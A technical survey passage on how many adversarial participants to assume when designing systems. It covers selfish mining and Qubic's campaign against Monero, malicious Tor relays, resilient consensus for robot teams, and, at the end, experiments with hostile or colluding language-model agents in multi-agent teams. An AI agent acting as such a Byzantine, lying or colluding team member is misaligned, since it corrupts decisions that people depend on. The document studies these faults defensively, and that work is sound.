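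Selfish mining also brings no benefit until the network adjusts the difficulty of its puzzles, according to *Examining Attacks on Consensus and Incentive Systems in Proof-of-Work Blockchains*, a 2024 literature review. The network makes this adjustment to keep blocks coming at a steady rate. A pool with 40 per cent of the hashrate and γ = 0 would earn 400 of every 1,000 blocks found if it mined honestly. If it mined selfishly, by Eyal and Sirer's equations, only 705 of those 1,000 blocks would stay on the chain, 341 of them the pool's, so at first it would earn less. The network would then make the puzzles easier until 1,000 blocks survived in the same time, and the pool would earn 484 of them.

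### From under 2 per cent to a claimed majority

Bitcoin mining requires specialised machines, while Monero's puzzle suits ordinary processors, so anyone with a computer can start or stop mining it. Qubic, led by Sergey Ivancheglo, attracted miners with better pay. According to Ved, in *Monero’s Stress Test & The Risks to PoW Security*, Qubic sold the Monero its miners earned and used the proceeds to buy and destroy some of its own tokens, which made mining for Qubic more profitable.

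The Block's *Qubic's bid for 51% of Monero's hashrate sparks controversy* (2025) reported that Qubic's share of the hashrate rose from under 2 per cent on 18 May to over 27 per cent by late July. Qubic was briefly the largest Monero pool, then fell to seventh after a backlash from Monero supporters. Ivancheglo said that he would take 51 per cent in August as a demonstration, and that the pool would stop reporting its hashrate after 2 August. Luke Parker, a developer, told DL News that Qubic's power had "wildly fluctuated" and that even its peak would have to roughly double to reach 51 per cent.

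On 12 August Qubic claimed to have reached 51 per cent. Around the same time, a longer branch from Qubic replaced the last six blocks of Monero's chain, about 12 minutes of records. A sponsored announcement, The Defiant's *Qubic Overtakes Monero’s Hash Rate in Live “51% Takeover Demo”*, said that Qubic had outpaced the rest of the network "over a sustained window" and had used selfish mining, which it said works from 33 to 40 per cent. A pool with a majority would not need selfish mining because, as Eyal and Sirer point out, it can take every reward without withholding blocks.

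The Qubic community paid one of its harshest critics to examine the claim. *The Qubic Minority Report* covers the 24 hours up to noon on 12 August and uses a key from Ivancheglo that proves which rewards went to Qubic's wallet. Qubic mined 250 of the 699 blocks on the chain in that period, or 36 per cent. The report puts Qubic's real share of the hashrate between 28 and 35 per cent, since selfish mining can inflate a pool's share of the surviving blocks. By Eyal and Sirer's formula, 28 per cent of the hashrate would produce 36 per cent of the blocks only if nearly every honest miner built on Qubic's branch in a tie. Later measurements showed that very few did, so a figure near 35 per cent is more likely.

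The pool could also have replaced the six blocks without a majority. A miner with share α who is six blocks behind will eventually catch up with probability (α/(1 − α))⁶, which is 0.3 per cent at a share of 28 per cent and 2.4 per cent at 35 per cent, so a pool that keeps trying for weeks can expect to succeed occasionally.

### Counting eleven weeks of blocks

The most thorough count comes from Lee and Kim (2025), in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*. Monero's blocks do not record which pool found them, so Lee and Kim had to work out which were Qubic's. After each weekly cycle, Qubic usually published a key that let anyone identify its rewards. Its blocks also had a distinctive pattern in a field that pools can fill as they like, and every block that the keys later confirmed as Qubic's had this pattern.

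Orphans were harder to find because public records of the chain leave them out. Lee and Kim ran their own Monero node for the last few weeks and collected orphans from five public nodes for the earlier period. Monero users who had intercepted Qubic's network traffic supplied additional orphans, including 22 blocks that no public node had received. Some orphans are probably still missing.

Lee and Kim attributed about 13,000 blocks to Qubic, which gave it an average share of 22.09 per cent. They also picked out ten periods of likely withholding, in which the network produced at least two orphans an hour for four hours or more. The results depend heavily on the length of time measured:

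| Who measured | Over what time | Qubic's share |
|---|---|---|
| Qubic | "a sustained window" | over 51% |
| Lee and Kim | a few hours, at the peaks | near or just above 50% |
| *The Qubic Minority Report* | 24 hours | 36% of surviving blocks |
| Lee and Kim | the ten withholding periods | 28% |
| Lee and Kim | about eleven weeks | 22% |

Qubic never reached 51 per cent over a whole day or week, and Lee and Kim conclude that it never had sustained control. Luck may explain some of the short peaks. Monero adds about 30 blocks an hour, and a pool with a steady 35 per cent of the hashrate will find more than half of them in about one hour out of 33. Over six hours, luck alone would almost never produce a majority, so a peak of that length means the pool had more hashing power for a while.

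A designer who had assumed 25 per cent, as OmniLedger does for its committees, would have been right on average over the eleven weeks but wrong in nine of the ten withholding periods. Whether the average or the share in a given period matters depends on what the system has to protect. A shop that accepts Monero needs to know the attacker's share in the minutes after a payment. Suppose the shop waits for enough blocks that an attacker starting that far behind has less than one chance in 1,000 of catching up, not counting any blocks the attacker has already found in secret. At a share of 22 per cent, the shop must wait for 6 blocks, or 12 minutes. It must wait for 12 blocks at 35 per cent and 35 blocks at 45 per cent, and no wait is long enough at 50 per cent.

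### What Qubic gained or lost

In the ten withholding periods, Qubic found 28.0 per cent of all blocks, including orphans. Lee and Kim estimate that it received 25.3 per cent of the rewards, though their block counts imply 25.9. Depending on which figure is used, it earned 7 to 10 per cent less than it would have by mining honestly. Over the whole eleven weeks, the loss was about 4 per cent. Their results table shows that the attack paid off in only two of the ten periods, the third and the ninth, although their text also lists the first and sixth.

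This happened because the network discarded 23 per cent of Qubic's blocks during those periods, compared with about 15 per cent of everyone else's. Lee and Kim's weekly estimates of γ are close to zero, apparently because Qubic's blocks reached other miners late. At that γ, selfish mining is profitable only above a share of about a third, and Qubic's average share was lower. For a 28 per cent share and γ = 0, Eyal and Sirer's formula gives 24.1 per cent of the rewards (Lee and Kim report 25.5, which does not follow from the formula). A more cautious strategy, which Qubic sometimes seemed to use, would have earned only 17.8 per cent.

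Qubic did slightly better than the formula predicts, and Lee and Kim think it attacked mainly when its hashrate was high. In the longest period its average share was 26 per cent, but it won 35 per cent of the ties, and they take the second figure as its real share while it was attacking. A γ of about 0.12 would also explain the 35 per cent, so the evidence for their view is thin.

The idea is sound in theory, and it makes the threshold less reliable as a safety limit. Lee and Kim prove that a pool whose average share is below the threshold can still profit by withholding blocks only while its share is above it. Suppose γ is zero and a pool has 20 per cent of the hashrate three quarters of the time and 40 per cent the rest, an average of 25 per cent. Honest mining earns it 250 of every 1,000 blocks. If it withholds blocks only when it has 40 per cent, it keeps 235 of the 926 that survive.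 Mining difficulty then falls until 1,000 blocks survive, and the pool keeps 254 of them.

A gain of less than 2 per cent is small, but anyone who looked only at the average of 25 per cent would have expected a loss. The proof assumes that the network sets its difficulty from an average over both phases. Monero keeps recalculating difficulty from recent blocks, so the attacker soon benefits. Bitcoin adjusts its difficulty only about every two weeks, which Lee and Kim think makes intermittent attacks less attractive there.

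Qubic also wanted more than mining income, since the campaign advertised its technology. It is unclear whether the advertising benefited Qubic, whose token was down 7 per cent when The Defiant's *Monero Faces Network Reorg as Community Split over Qubic’s Role* appeared. A designer should not rely on financial losses to deter an attacker, because Qubic kept up a loss-making attack for weeks, and Monero's users had less reliable confirmations throughout.

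### A share that money could buy

Qubic's share of Monero mining rose more than tenfold in about ten weeks, without anyone having to break into a machine. The number of miners it had mostly reflected how well it was paying at the time, so that number is a less reliable guide to the following year than a count of defective chips would be.

Recruiting honest miners also shifts the balance faster than adding new machines. If honest miners have 100 units of computing power, an attacker needs 100 new units to match them, but only 50 if those units are recruited from the honest miners. *The Qubic Minority Report* estimates from the difficulty record that Qubic raised Monero's total hashrate by only around 5 per cent. Most of Qubic's power therefore probably came from people who were already mining Monero, or who replaced miners that had left.

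Nobody had a reliable estimate of what a majority would cost. Ved puts the income of all Monero miners at about $120,000 a day. Dan Dadybayo, a researcher quoted by The Block, thought an attacker could buy a majority for $7,000 to $10,000 a day. This is plausible if the attacker sells the coins its recruits mine and has to fund only a bonus, equal to 12 to 17 per cent of half the miners' income. In CryptoSlate's *Monero hit by critical 51% attack as Qubic gains control of network*, the technology chief of the wallet maker Ledger put the cost at $75 million a day. That is more than 600 times what all the miners earned, so it can hardly be the cost of recruiting half of them.

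For a system that anyone can join, the cost of outbidding honest participants is therefore more useful than last month's adversary fraction. Designers have to recalculate it whenever rewards or token prices change. An attacker who expects to profit in some other way may also pay more than the participants are worth to the system.

Hiring strangers has a drawback for the attacker, who must tell them what to work on. By Lee and Kim's account, which they treat as anecdotal, Monero users watched the instructions Qubic sent out, reconstructed its secret blocks and tried to publish them first. Qubic encrypted its miners' solutions, but the users quickly broke the first scheme. Qubic then began leaving some transactions out of the instructions until it published the block, so outsiders could no longer rebuild its blocks in time.

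## The Tor network: malicious relays counted over a decade

Tor hides who is visiting which website by sending traffic through three servers, called relays, whose bandwidth is contributed by volunteers. *MirageFlow* (Sendner, Stang and colleagues, 2024) reports that about two million people use Tor every day. The user's software picks the relays at random and encrypts the traffic in layers, so that each relay's operator can see only the previous and the next stop. The operator of the first relay, the entry, can see the user's address but not the destination, and the operator of the last one, the exit, can see the destination but not the user's address. How much an attacker can see therefore depends on how much of the network's bandwidth the attacker supplies.

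An attacker who runs both the entry and exit relays of a path can match the timing of traffic at both ends and work out which user is visiting which website. Other attacks need only one end. *Identifying and characterizing Sybils in the Tor network* (2016) explains that an attacker running an exit can read or alter anything the website does not encrypt, and one running an entry can sometimes guess the website from packet sizes and timing.

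Tor users' software picks faster relays more often, in proportion to a weight based largely on measured speed, so the number of relays in a network may not reflect how often they are picked. In August 2026, 1AEO's *networks by guard count* listed one operator's network with 1,057 relays and 4.9 per cent of Tor's total weight. The hosting company OVH had 626 relays but 12 per cent of the weight.

### Both ends of a path

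An attacker with a share g of the entry weight and a share e of the exit weight controls both ends of a random path with probability g·e. An attacker with a tenth of each can expose 1 per cent of paths, and one with a third of each can expose 11 per cent. The Tor Project uses the same estimate. Exposure grows steadily with the attacker's share, without the tolerance limit at which a voting protocol's protection suddenly fails.

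Multiplying the two shares assumes that the choice of entry does not affect the choice of exit. Tor never uses two relays from the same declared family, or with similar network addresses, in one path. These rules make little difference to an attacker who declares no family and rents servers from many providers.

If the software picked a new entry for every path, regular users would sooner or later get a path with two hostile ends. Tor therefore normally keeps the same entry for two to three months. After N paths, the chance that a user has had at least one exposed path is

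1 − (1 − g·e)ᴺ with a new entry each time, and

g × (1 − (1 − e)ᴺ) with the same entry throughout.

With g = 16 per cent and e = 5 per cent, the shares reported for an operator known as KAX17, this gives:

| Paths used | New entry each time | Same entry throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 7.7% | 6.4% |
| 100 | 55% | 15.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.97% | 16.0% |

The attacker sees 0.8 per cent of all paths on average in both cases. With a fixed entry, all the exposure falls on 16 per cent of users, who have one path in 20 exposed, and everyone else is protected until their entry changes. If a path lasts ten minutes, as the forum post *How probable a 3 compromised Tor relays?* assumes, the affected users are first exposed after about 200 minutes of use on average.

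The protection weakens over time. A user uses four to six entry relays a year, so if the attacker kept 16 per cent of the entry weight all year, between 50 and 65 per cent of users would have a hostile entry relay at some point. A designer needs to know both how large the attackers' share is and how long they keep it.

### Relays caught tampering

For *Spoiled Onions*, Winter and Lindskog (2014) wrote a program to find hostile exits. It connects to decoy websites and servers through every exit relay and checks whether anything has changed on the way. They scanned nearly 1,000 exits several times a week for about four months. They listed 25 bad relays, including two they had found by hand before writing the program. Three of the 25 only blocked some websites, because of national censorship or a badly chosen filter.

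The 25 relays amount to about 2.5 per cent of exits, but they were not all online at once. Together they offered about 43 megabytes a second, while Tor's exits carried more than 1,000, so the 25 had at most about 4 per cent of exit capacity. Nineteen of them used forged certificates from the same invented authority and so probably belonged to one attacker. If so, the 22 relays that tampered with traffic had at most four operators.

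Some of the relays tampered with as few as 12 per cent of connections, and at one point the largest group targeted Facebook but none of the other popular sites that Winter and Lindskog tried, so such relays can pass many tests. A scan for tampering also misses an exit that reads traffic without altering it. Earlier researchers had found ten eavesdropping relays in ten months by sending decoy passwords through the exits and waiting for someone to use them.

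The 2016 study ran the same program with additional tests from August 2014 to January 2016 and found 251 malicious exits, about 14 a month compared with six in the earlier scan. The extra tests may explain some of the increase. The study also searched nine years of archived records for groups of Sybil relays, identified by their joining and leaving together or having similar settings. Of the 20 groups described in detail, seven tampered with traffic, four belonged to research projects, two were probably botnets and one looked like a prank. The purpose of the other six is unknown.

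The prank involved 4,615 relays, in a network that had about 7,000 a year later. The Tor Project began rejecting them after ten hours, before they had been online long enough to get the directory role they had requested. A smaller group that redirected Bitcoin users to fake websites was much harder to find. It started with two relays, grew slowly for eight months and varied its settings, so only the tampering tests detected it.

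### One operator with a quarter of the exits

A relay operator and researcher known as nusenu found a much larger attacker in 2020. In *How Malicious Tor Relays are Exploiting Users in 2020 (Part I)*, nusenu calculated that a user had a 23.95 per cent chance of picking one of the attacker's more than 380 exits on 22 May. The Tor Project's *Tor security advisory* gives a similar figure, about 23 per cent of exit capacity. The exits left most traffic alone but stopped some cryptocurrency websites from switching visitors to an encrypted connection. According to nusenu, the attacker then replaced Bitcoin addresses on the page to redirect payments.

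This attacker did not need any entry relays. With 24 per cent of the exit weight, it could tamper with nearly one path in four, and a user who picked an exit ten times had a more than 90 per cent chance of using at least one of the attacker's relays.

Removing the malicious relays worked only temporarily. Tor's directory authorities, a small group of trusted servers that vote every hour on which relays users may pick, removed batches of them three times. After one removal, the attacker's share of exit capacity rose from 4 per cent back to 22 per cent in under 30 days. The Record's *Thousands of Tor exit nodes attacked cryptocurrency users over the past year* (2021) reported a new peak of 27 per cent in February 2021. The attacker had avoided notice partly by adding relays slowly. When it tried to bring back more than 1,000 at once that May, Tor noticed within a day, but the attacker still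 had 4 to 6 per cent of exit capacity afterwards.

A designer who measured the attacker's share just after a removal would have assumed 4 per cent, but a month later the share was more than five times that. Like Qubic in Monero, this attacker could add capacity quickly because it did not have to break into anyone's machine.

### KAX17: a large share and no proven attack

KAX17 ran mostly entry and middle relays. The Record's *A mysterious threat actor is running hundreds of malicious Tor relays* reported nusenu's findings that the group had been active since at least 2017 and ran more than 900 relays at its peak, about a tenth of the network. At one point a user had a 16 per cent chance of entering Tor through a KAX17 relay, a 35 per cent chance of using one of its middle relays and up to a 5 per cent chance of leaving through one of its exits.

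KAX17 would therefore have controlled both the entry and exit relays on 0.8 per cent of paths, as shown in the table above, and all three relays on 0.28 per cent. Both figures are upper estimates, because the exit share was "up to" 5 per cent and may have peaked at a different time from the entry share.

The Tor Project removed KAX17's exits in October 2020. About a year later, it removed roughly 600 other relays in one day, most of them middle relays. Tor's announcement, *Recent rejection of relays* (Koppen, 2021), reported no evidence that these relays had attacked anyone. Tor removed them because attacks from the middle position were possible.

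Nusenu judged the relays malicious because someone was paying for hundreds of fast servers in more than 50 networks, without contact details or any visible income, and kept replacing the ones Tor removed. An email address from some of the early relays also appeared on Tor's mailing list, where its owner argued against removing them.

The two sides had already disagreed about the exit attacker. In August 2020 nusenu wrote that several signs suggested the attacker still had over 10 per cent of exit capacity. Tor's co-founder Roger Dingledine replied in nusenu's mailing-list thread that nobody had shown Tor any relays that were currently attacking users, and asked people to report any they found. Days later, nusenu reported that someone had confirmed the same attack tools on some of the suspected relays. That supports the method but does not confirm the full 10 per cent.

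Requiring proof works reasonably well for exits that tamper with traffic, because anyone can repeat the test, but not for relays that only record traffic. If Tor counted only proven attackers, its count of relays trying to identify users could be close to zero no matter how many there were. Acting on suspicion can remove honest relays, because the Tor Project often cannot tell whether ten new relays at a cheap hosting company belong to ten volunteers or to one person. Removing honest relays with 10 per cent of the network's capacity would raise an attacker's share from 9 per cent to 10 per cent.

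Tor's own record of finding malicious relays improved in 2021. Koppen reported that Tor's scans and investigations had found 680 of the 681 relays on its 2021 list of attackers, though the list did not include the group of May 2021. He had no hard data for earlier years. In the Tor blog post *Malicious relays and the health of the Tor network*, gk (2022) acknowledges that KAX17 lasted for months or even years because Tor had too few people and tools to look for such groups, and because staff, volunteers and directory authorities did not always trust one another.

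1AEO's *Tor Network Health Dashboard* lists 10,043 relays in 2026, of which 59, or 0.6 per cent, carry the label "BadExit". Users' software no longer picks these relays as exits. The count is a poor measure of how many relays are hostile, because it may include some that are only misconfigured and it leaves out hostile relays that Tor has not yet caught.

### Limiting the share instead of estimating it

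Tor's directory authorities can also limit how much traffic unfamiliar relays receive, a power that designers of open networks rarely have. In 2020 nusenu proposed that any new operator with more than 0.5 per cent of entry or exit capacity have to confirm a postal address. Only six new operators were that large, so Tor would have needed to send at most six letters. An attacker who wanted 24 per cent of exit capacity without confirming an address would have needed at least 48 separate identities. The 2020 attacker was already posing as several unrelated groups, but 48 would have been much harder to maintain.

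The Tor Project proposed guaranteeing relays it knew a minimum share of the traffic, such as 50 or 75 per cent. By nusenu's count, known organisations usually had about 60 per cent of exit capacity, and the attack pushed them below 50 per cent. If they had fallen only slightly below it, a 50 per cent minimum would have made almost no difference, but a 75 per cent minimum would have roughly halved the attacker's share, to about 12 per cent.

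The higher minimum would also have reduced Tor's capacity every day to limit an attack that might come only occasionally. If relays with 60 per cent of exit capacity must carry 75 per cent of the traffic, half of the remaining capacity lies idle and the exits can carry a fifth less traffic in total.

### Weight without bandwidth

Both proposals require Tor to measure each operator's capacity correctly, but an attacker can prevent this. Six servers measure the relays by downloading files through two-relay paths. Ordinary paths have at least three relays, so a relay can recognise a test, drop its users' traffic and give the test its full speed.

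Sendner and colleagues extend this trick to many relays on one server. Whichever relay is under test gets the whole server's bandwidth, so 20 relays can look almost like 20 servers. In a small private network, the measured bandwidth rose nearly in proportion to the number of relays. This attack avoids the cost described in the 2016 study, which had argued that nobody could run 100 relays without paying for the resources of 100.

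Sendner and colleagues calculate that ten servers, each posing as 109 relays, could attract half of Tor's traffic. At 100 megabytes a second each, the servers' real capacity would be about 0.6 per cent of the network total that 1AEO lists for 2026. The attack would probably be hard to hide, because Tor would have to overlook 1,090 new relays and users would notice if half of all paths ran through ten overloaded servers. Tor's research safety board did not approve a test on the live network. Sendner and colleagues found groups of real relays with suspiciously similar bandwidth and uptime, but could not establish whether they were hostile.

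### Honest relays taken over in 2026

On 2 October 2026 a researcher known as Kaba logged in to a server through Tor and received a warning that the server's identity had changed. Kaba then tested about 3,000 exits and found 333 that diverted such logins to the same 12 machines, which could record passwords, according to CNews' *Хакеры захватили сотни серверов браузера Tor ради кражи паролей* (2026). The attackers had broken into volunteers' existing servers and turned some non-exit relays into exits.

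The 333 relays were about 11 per cent of all exits. A separate analysis of public data found 377 relays from 59 operators with the same suspicious settings, whose combined share of exit weight peaked at 7.46 per cent on 4 October. Its author cautioned that matching settings do not prove a break-in. In one confirmed case, the attackers logged in to the server that managed a family of relays, an example of correlated compromise.

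Confirming postal addresses would not have stopped this attack, because the operators were honest. Guaranteeing a share for known relays could even have helped an attacker who took over those relays. Infobae's *Piratas informáticos secuestraron 333 nodos de salida de la red Tor* (2026) reports that the directory authorities began marking the hijacked relays as bad exits on 4 October, two days after Kaba noticed the attack.

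Encryption limits the damage even when the hostile share is unknown. In 2022 gk expected exit attacks to become much less attractive once Tor's browser required encrypted websites by default. The attackers of 2026 targeted remote logins and email, which that browser setting does not cover. They could capture the passwords of users who ignored the warning but could not intercept logins that used a cryptographic key.

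## Robot teams: tolerance paid for in communication links

The servers, phones and relays in the earlier cases can all reach one another over the internet. Robots in a field or a mine often can't, because each robot's radio reaches only those nearby. To agree on a heading, each robot can repeatedly replace its heading with the average of its own and its neighbours'. Honest robots reach agreement this way on any connected network, but if one robot never changes its heading, all the others will eventually converge on it.

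LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, proposed a filter against such robots, called W-MSR (Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced). The designer chooses a number F, which is this field's symbol for f̂. In each round, every robot takes three steps:

1. It collects its neighbours' current values and sorts them.
2. Of the values above its own, it drops the F highest, or all of them if there are fewer than F. Of the values below its own, it drops the F lowest in the same way.
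3. It averages the remaining values with its own and adopts the result.

Suppose a robot is heading 40 degrees and its neighbours report 10, 35, 42, 50 and 90. With F = 1, it drops the 10 and the 90, averages the rest with its own heading, and turns to 41.75. With F = 2, it also drops the 35 and the 50, and turns to 41. Unlike the trimmed mean of Su and Shahrampour, the rule never discards the robot's own value. Like any trimming, it loses some accuracy, but the bigger drawback for robots is the extra communication links it requires.

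As long as no honest robot has more than F bad neighbours, the honest robots' values stay within their starting range. A hostile robot can still choose where in that range they end up. Saulnier, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs*, simulated 20 robots, one of them hostile and in contact with all the others. With the same honest starting values, the team settled on 5.4 when the hostile robot kept sending 4, and on 9.5 when it kept sending 11.

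### Which networks are certain to agree

The filter can prevent agreement even when every robot is honest. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with eight robots in two groups of four. Each robot is linked to every other robot in its group and to two robots in the other group. The robots in one group all start at one value, and those in the other all start at a different value. With F = 2, each robot drops the only two values it receives from the other group, so no robot ever changes its value. This happens even though the network has 20 of the 28 possible links and an attacker would have to remove five robots to split it in two.

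Agreement therefore depends on both the number of links and their arrangement. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of its robots, at least one group contains a robot with r or more neighbours outside its group. Suppose the two groups hold different values and that robot has 2F + 1 outside neighbours. At most F of them are bad, so at least F + 1 are honest. The robot drops at most F values on that side of its own value, so it must use at least one honest value from outside, and the groups move closer.

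A stricter property, (r, s)-robustness, also depends on how many robots are open to outside influence. It requires that, for any two groups, either every robot in one of them has at least r neighbours outside its own group, or at least s robots across the two groups do. With r = s = F + 1, there are too few bad robots to account for all the robots with that many outside neighbours.

The limit on bad robots can apply to the whole team (F-total) or to each honest robot's neighbours (F-local). LeBlanc and colleagues call a robot malicious if it breaks the rule but sends all its neighbours the same value, which is natural with broadcast radio. A Byzantine robot may also send different values to different neighbours. If the links are fixed and every message arrives on time, agreement requires the following:

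| Limit | Malicious robots | Byzantine robots |
|---|---|---|
| F in the whole team | (F + 1, F + 1)-robust | honest robots' own network is (F + 1)-robust |
| F among each robot's neighbours | (2F + 1)-robust is enough, (F + 1)-robust is necessary | honest robots' own network is (F + 1)-robust |

Each condition is necessary and sufficient, except the one in the lower left cell. A (2F + 1)-robust network is sufficient in all four cases. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adapts the filter and these conditions to language-model agents.

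### Ten robots

In a ring of ten robots, each has two neighbours. If five robots in a row start out heading north and the other five east, each robot at a boundary between the two groups has only one neighbour that disagrees with it. With F = 1, it drops that neighbour's value, and the team never agrees. The ring works only with F = 0, which is plain averaging.

Saulnier and colleagues prove that a robot team can tolerate a malicious robot with far fewer links than a fully connected network has. They assign every point on the ground to the nearest robot and link robots whose territories touch, which many robot teams already do to divide up work. The resulting network is always (2, 2)-robust, and also linking each robot to its neighbours' neighbours makes it (3, 3)-robust.

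The table applies this to ten robots in two staggered lines, each robot one spacing from its nearest neighbours. It shows how many bad robots each network tolerates anywhere in the team:

| Network | Links | Radio range, in spacings | Malicious | Byzantine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two lines, nearest neighbours | 17 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two lines, also neighbours' neighbours | 30 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
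| Two lines, fully connected | 45 | 4.6 | 4 | 3 |

The last row matches the general limits for ten agents, under a half for malicious robots and under a third for Byzantine ones.

Tolerating two malicious robots instead of one takes 13 more links and twice the radio range. In open space, the transmitting power required rises with the square of the range, so doubling the range takes four times the power and full connection takes 21 times. With more links, more robots share the same channel and each has more messages to receive, but the number of transmissions doesn't necessarily rise, because a broadcast reaches every neighbour at once.

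A designer who can choose the links freely may need fewer. In *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness*, Lee and Panagou (2025) worked out the fewest links that give a network the highest robustness possible for its size. For ten robots, 33 links are enough to tolerate two Byzantine robots among any robot's neighbours. Tolerating the maximum of four malicious robots in the team takes 43 of the 45 possible links, so a designer who assumes that many can leave out only two.

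Robots can relay messages instead of using more direct links. Su and Shahrampour point out that if coding stops robots from altering the messages they pass on, every honest robot can hear every other as long as the bad ones cannot cut the network in two. Even the ring would then tolerate one bad robot, but messages between that robot's two neighbors would have to cross eight links instead of two. Su and Shahrampour add that forwarding may use a lot of resources or be infeasible on some wireless networks.

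### Larger teams

LeBlanc and colleagues prove that an r-robust network stays r-robust if every new robot links to at least r robots already in it. A designer can therefore start with one of Lee and Panagou's small networks and extend it. For 300 robots, this method gives the following numbers of links, which are sufficient though perhaps not the fewest possible:

| Bad robots allowed (F) | Share of the team | Links | Average neighbours per robot |
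|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 894 | 6 |
| 3 | 1% | 2,072 | 14 |
| 30 | 10% | 16,409 | 109 |
| 74 | 25% | 33,525 | 224 |

Assuming that 25 per cent of the robots are adversarial, instead of 1 per cent, requires 16 times as many links. The number of links grows in proportion to the team's size if the number of adversaries, F, is fixed, but roughly with the square of the team's size if F is a fixed share of the team. In the second case, most robots would need radio contact with others far away.

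The shares in the table assume that the bad robots may be anywhere. If they are spread out, a team can tolerate many more. For example, suppose 100 robots stand in two staggered lines, with links to neighbours' neighbours and F = 1. If every ninth robot is bad, starting with the first, 12 are bad, but no honest robot has more than one bad neighbour, so agreement is still certain. If only two robots are bad but side by side, their shared neighbours drop one false value and use the other. The team can therefore tolerate 12 per cent bad robots in one arrangement and fail at 2 per cent in another, so a designer needs to know whether an attacker can choose which robots to take over.

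Checking an arbitrary network's robustness is slow because the number of ways to pick two groups roughly triples with each added robot, from about 59,000 for ten to more than a billion for 19. Saulnier and colleagues stopped at 19 robots in their tests. Designers can skip the check by using formations already proven to be robust.

### Simulated attacks

Saulnier and colleagues tested one or two hostile robots because their proofs cover those numbers. In a team of 100 with two hostile robots, setting F to 1 worked on the sparser network, apparently because no honest robot had both as neighbours. With the same setting on the denser network, the honest robots drifted towards a hostile robot's value because more of them had both as neighbours. When F was set to 2, the honest robots on the denser network rejected both hostile robots. Extra links protect a team only if F is high enough, and otherwise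 they expose more honest robots to the attackers.

Setting F too high also did harm. On the sparser network, F = 2 prevented a team with no hostile robots from agreeing on a meeting point. Some robots there had only two neighbours and could discard both neighbours' values in every round.

Another test measured the delay when a team mapped a hallway while a hostile robot reported walls that did not exist. With plain averaging, one honest robot considered its map complete after 13 rounds. With the filter, it took 26 rounds, and the whole team took 36 to agree. A robot using the filter learns nothing about a spot until more than one neighbour has information about it. The comparison probably overstates the delay, because the robots using plain averaging believed in the false walls and left part of the hallway unexplored.

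Lee and Panagou simulated much larger hostile shares. In networks of 49 and 50 agents, they made 12 agents (about 24 per cent) malicious in one test and 24 (about 48 per cent) in another. These were the largest numbers that the networks were certain to tolerate, so they test the theory and are not estimates of a likely attack. The filter worked in every case. In smaller networks of nine and ten agents, again with as many malicious agents as the theory allows, removing a single link was enough to prevent agreement.

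Moving robots often lose links, but LeBlanc and colleagues prove that malicious robots cannot prevent agreement if the network regains the required robustness at regular intervals. In a simulation with 14 agents, one of them malicious, they removed about half of the links in nine rounds out of ten, and the honest agents still agreed, but more slowly. The known guarantee for robots that follow designated leaders is stricter. *Maintaining Strong r-Robustness in Reconfigurable Multi-Robot Networks using Control Barrier Functions* (2024) relies on a related condition that the network must meet at every moment.

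### Assuming Byzantine robots by default

In *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), Liu, Guo and colleagues survey attacks on robots controlled by large AI models. They recommend that designers of multi-robot systems assume by default that some robots are Byzantine, including robots that make false claims or collude. They also warn that defences must keep up with the robot's control cycle and that large AI models are too slow to judge every action, so they suggest fast geometric checks on each movement and slower AI reviews when something looks wrong.

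The warning does not rule out W-MSR, which only sorts and averages a few numbers. Its delay comes from the number of rounds. If robots exchange values ten times a second, 26 rounds take 2.6 seconds, and a drone flying at 10 metres a second covers 26 metres in that time. That delay may be acceptable for choosing a heading in open air but not for avoiding a collision.

The recommendation covers what a compromised robot might do, but not how many robots will be compromised. Following it requires more links even for one bad robot. In the two-line formation, tolerating a Byzantine robot takes 30 links, compared with 17 for a malicious one. A designer who can place links freely needs 24: nine among the first five robots, then three for each of the other five. If all the robots hear the same broadcasts, a bad robot has little chance to tell them different things, so the weaker assumption, that it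 is malicious, may be enough.

None of these works bases its number of bad robots on a count of compromised machines. Liu and colleagues collected 58 records of attacks, four of which involve communication between robots or other agents, but they caution that such counts reflect researchers' attention rather than how often attacks happen. The nearest substitutes, both from other kinds of machine, are Google's figure of one bad chip in 1,000 for hardware faults and the television-box botnets for devices compromised before sale. Neither covers a robot's sensors, for which Hampel's figure of 1 to 10 per cent gross errors in routine measurements may be a better guide.

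If each of ten robots independently has a 1 per cent chance of being bad, more than one is bad in about one case in 230, and more than two in about one in 8,800. At 0.1 per cent, more than one is bad in about one case in 22,000. At those rates, F = 1 or 2 would be enough for many tasks, and the 43 links needed for F = 4 would be hard to justify. As with replicated servers, though, the odds change if one bad software update can reach the whole team.

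## Teams of language-model agents: the fractions assumed in experiments

Agents built on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, exchange text rather than numerical headings, which a robot can sort and average. A team of them might write software, solve a maths problem or decide whether to approve a payment, and what one agent writes becomes part of what the next one reads.

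The simplest way to combine the agents' answers is a vote, in which each agent answers separately and the most common answer wins. In a debate, the agents read one another's answers and reasoning, then revise their own, usually over several rounds. A team may also have a coordinator that hands out parts of the task, or a leader that proposes an answer for the others to accept or reject.

Jo (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, points out that a hostile leader can waste a whole round and proposes a design with no leader. One group of agents writes answers, a second group scores them, and the answer with the best combined score wins. In a simulation, the second group took about 221 seconds to agree regardless of how many agents were hostile, while leader-based designs took longer with each additional hostile leader. The comparison assumes that all the hostile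 leaders go first. If a fifth of the agents are hostile and each leader is drawn at random, the first three leaders are all hostile in only one of 125 cases.

### The assumed fractions

Experiments on teams of language-model agents assume very different fractions of bad agents. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used one faulty agent per team. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, November 2025) went up to six bad agents out of seven, and beyond that in an appendix. Lee and colleagues, who adapted the robots' filter to language models in May 2026, allowed for three bad agents.

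| Experiment | Bad agents | Share | Reason for the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 1 of 2 to 5 | 20–50% | to study one fault without interference from others |
| Jo | up to 7 of 15 evaluators | 47% | the limit of the scoring rule |
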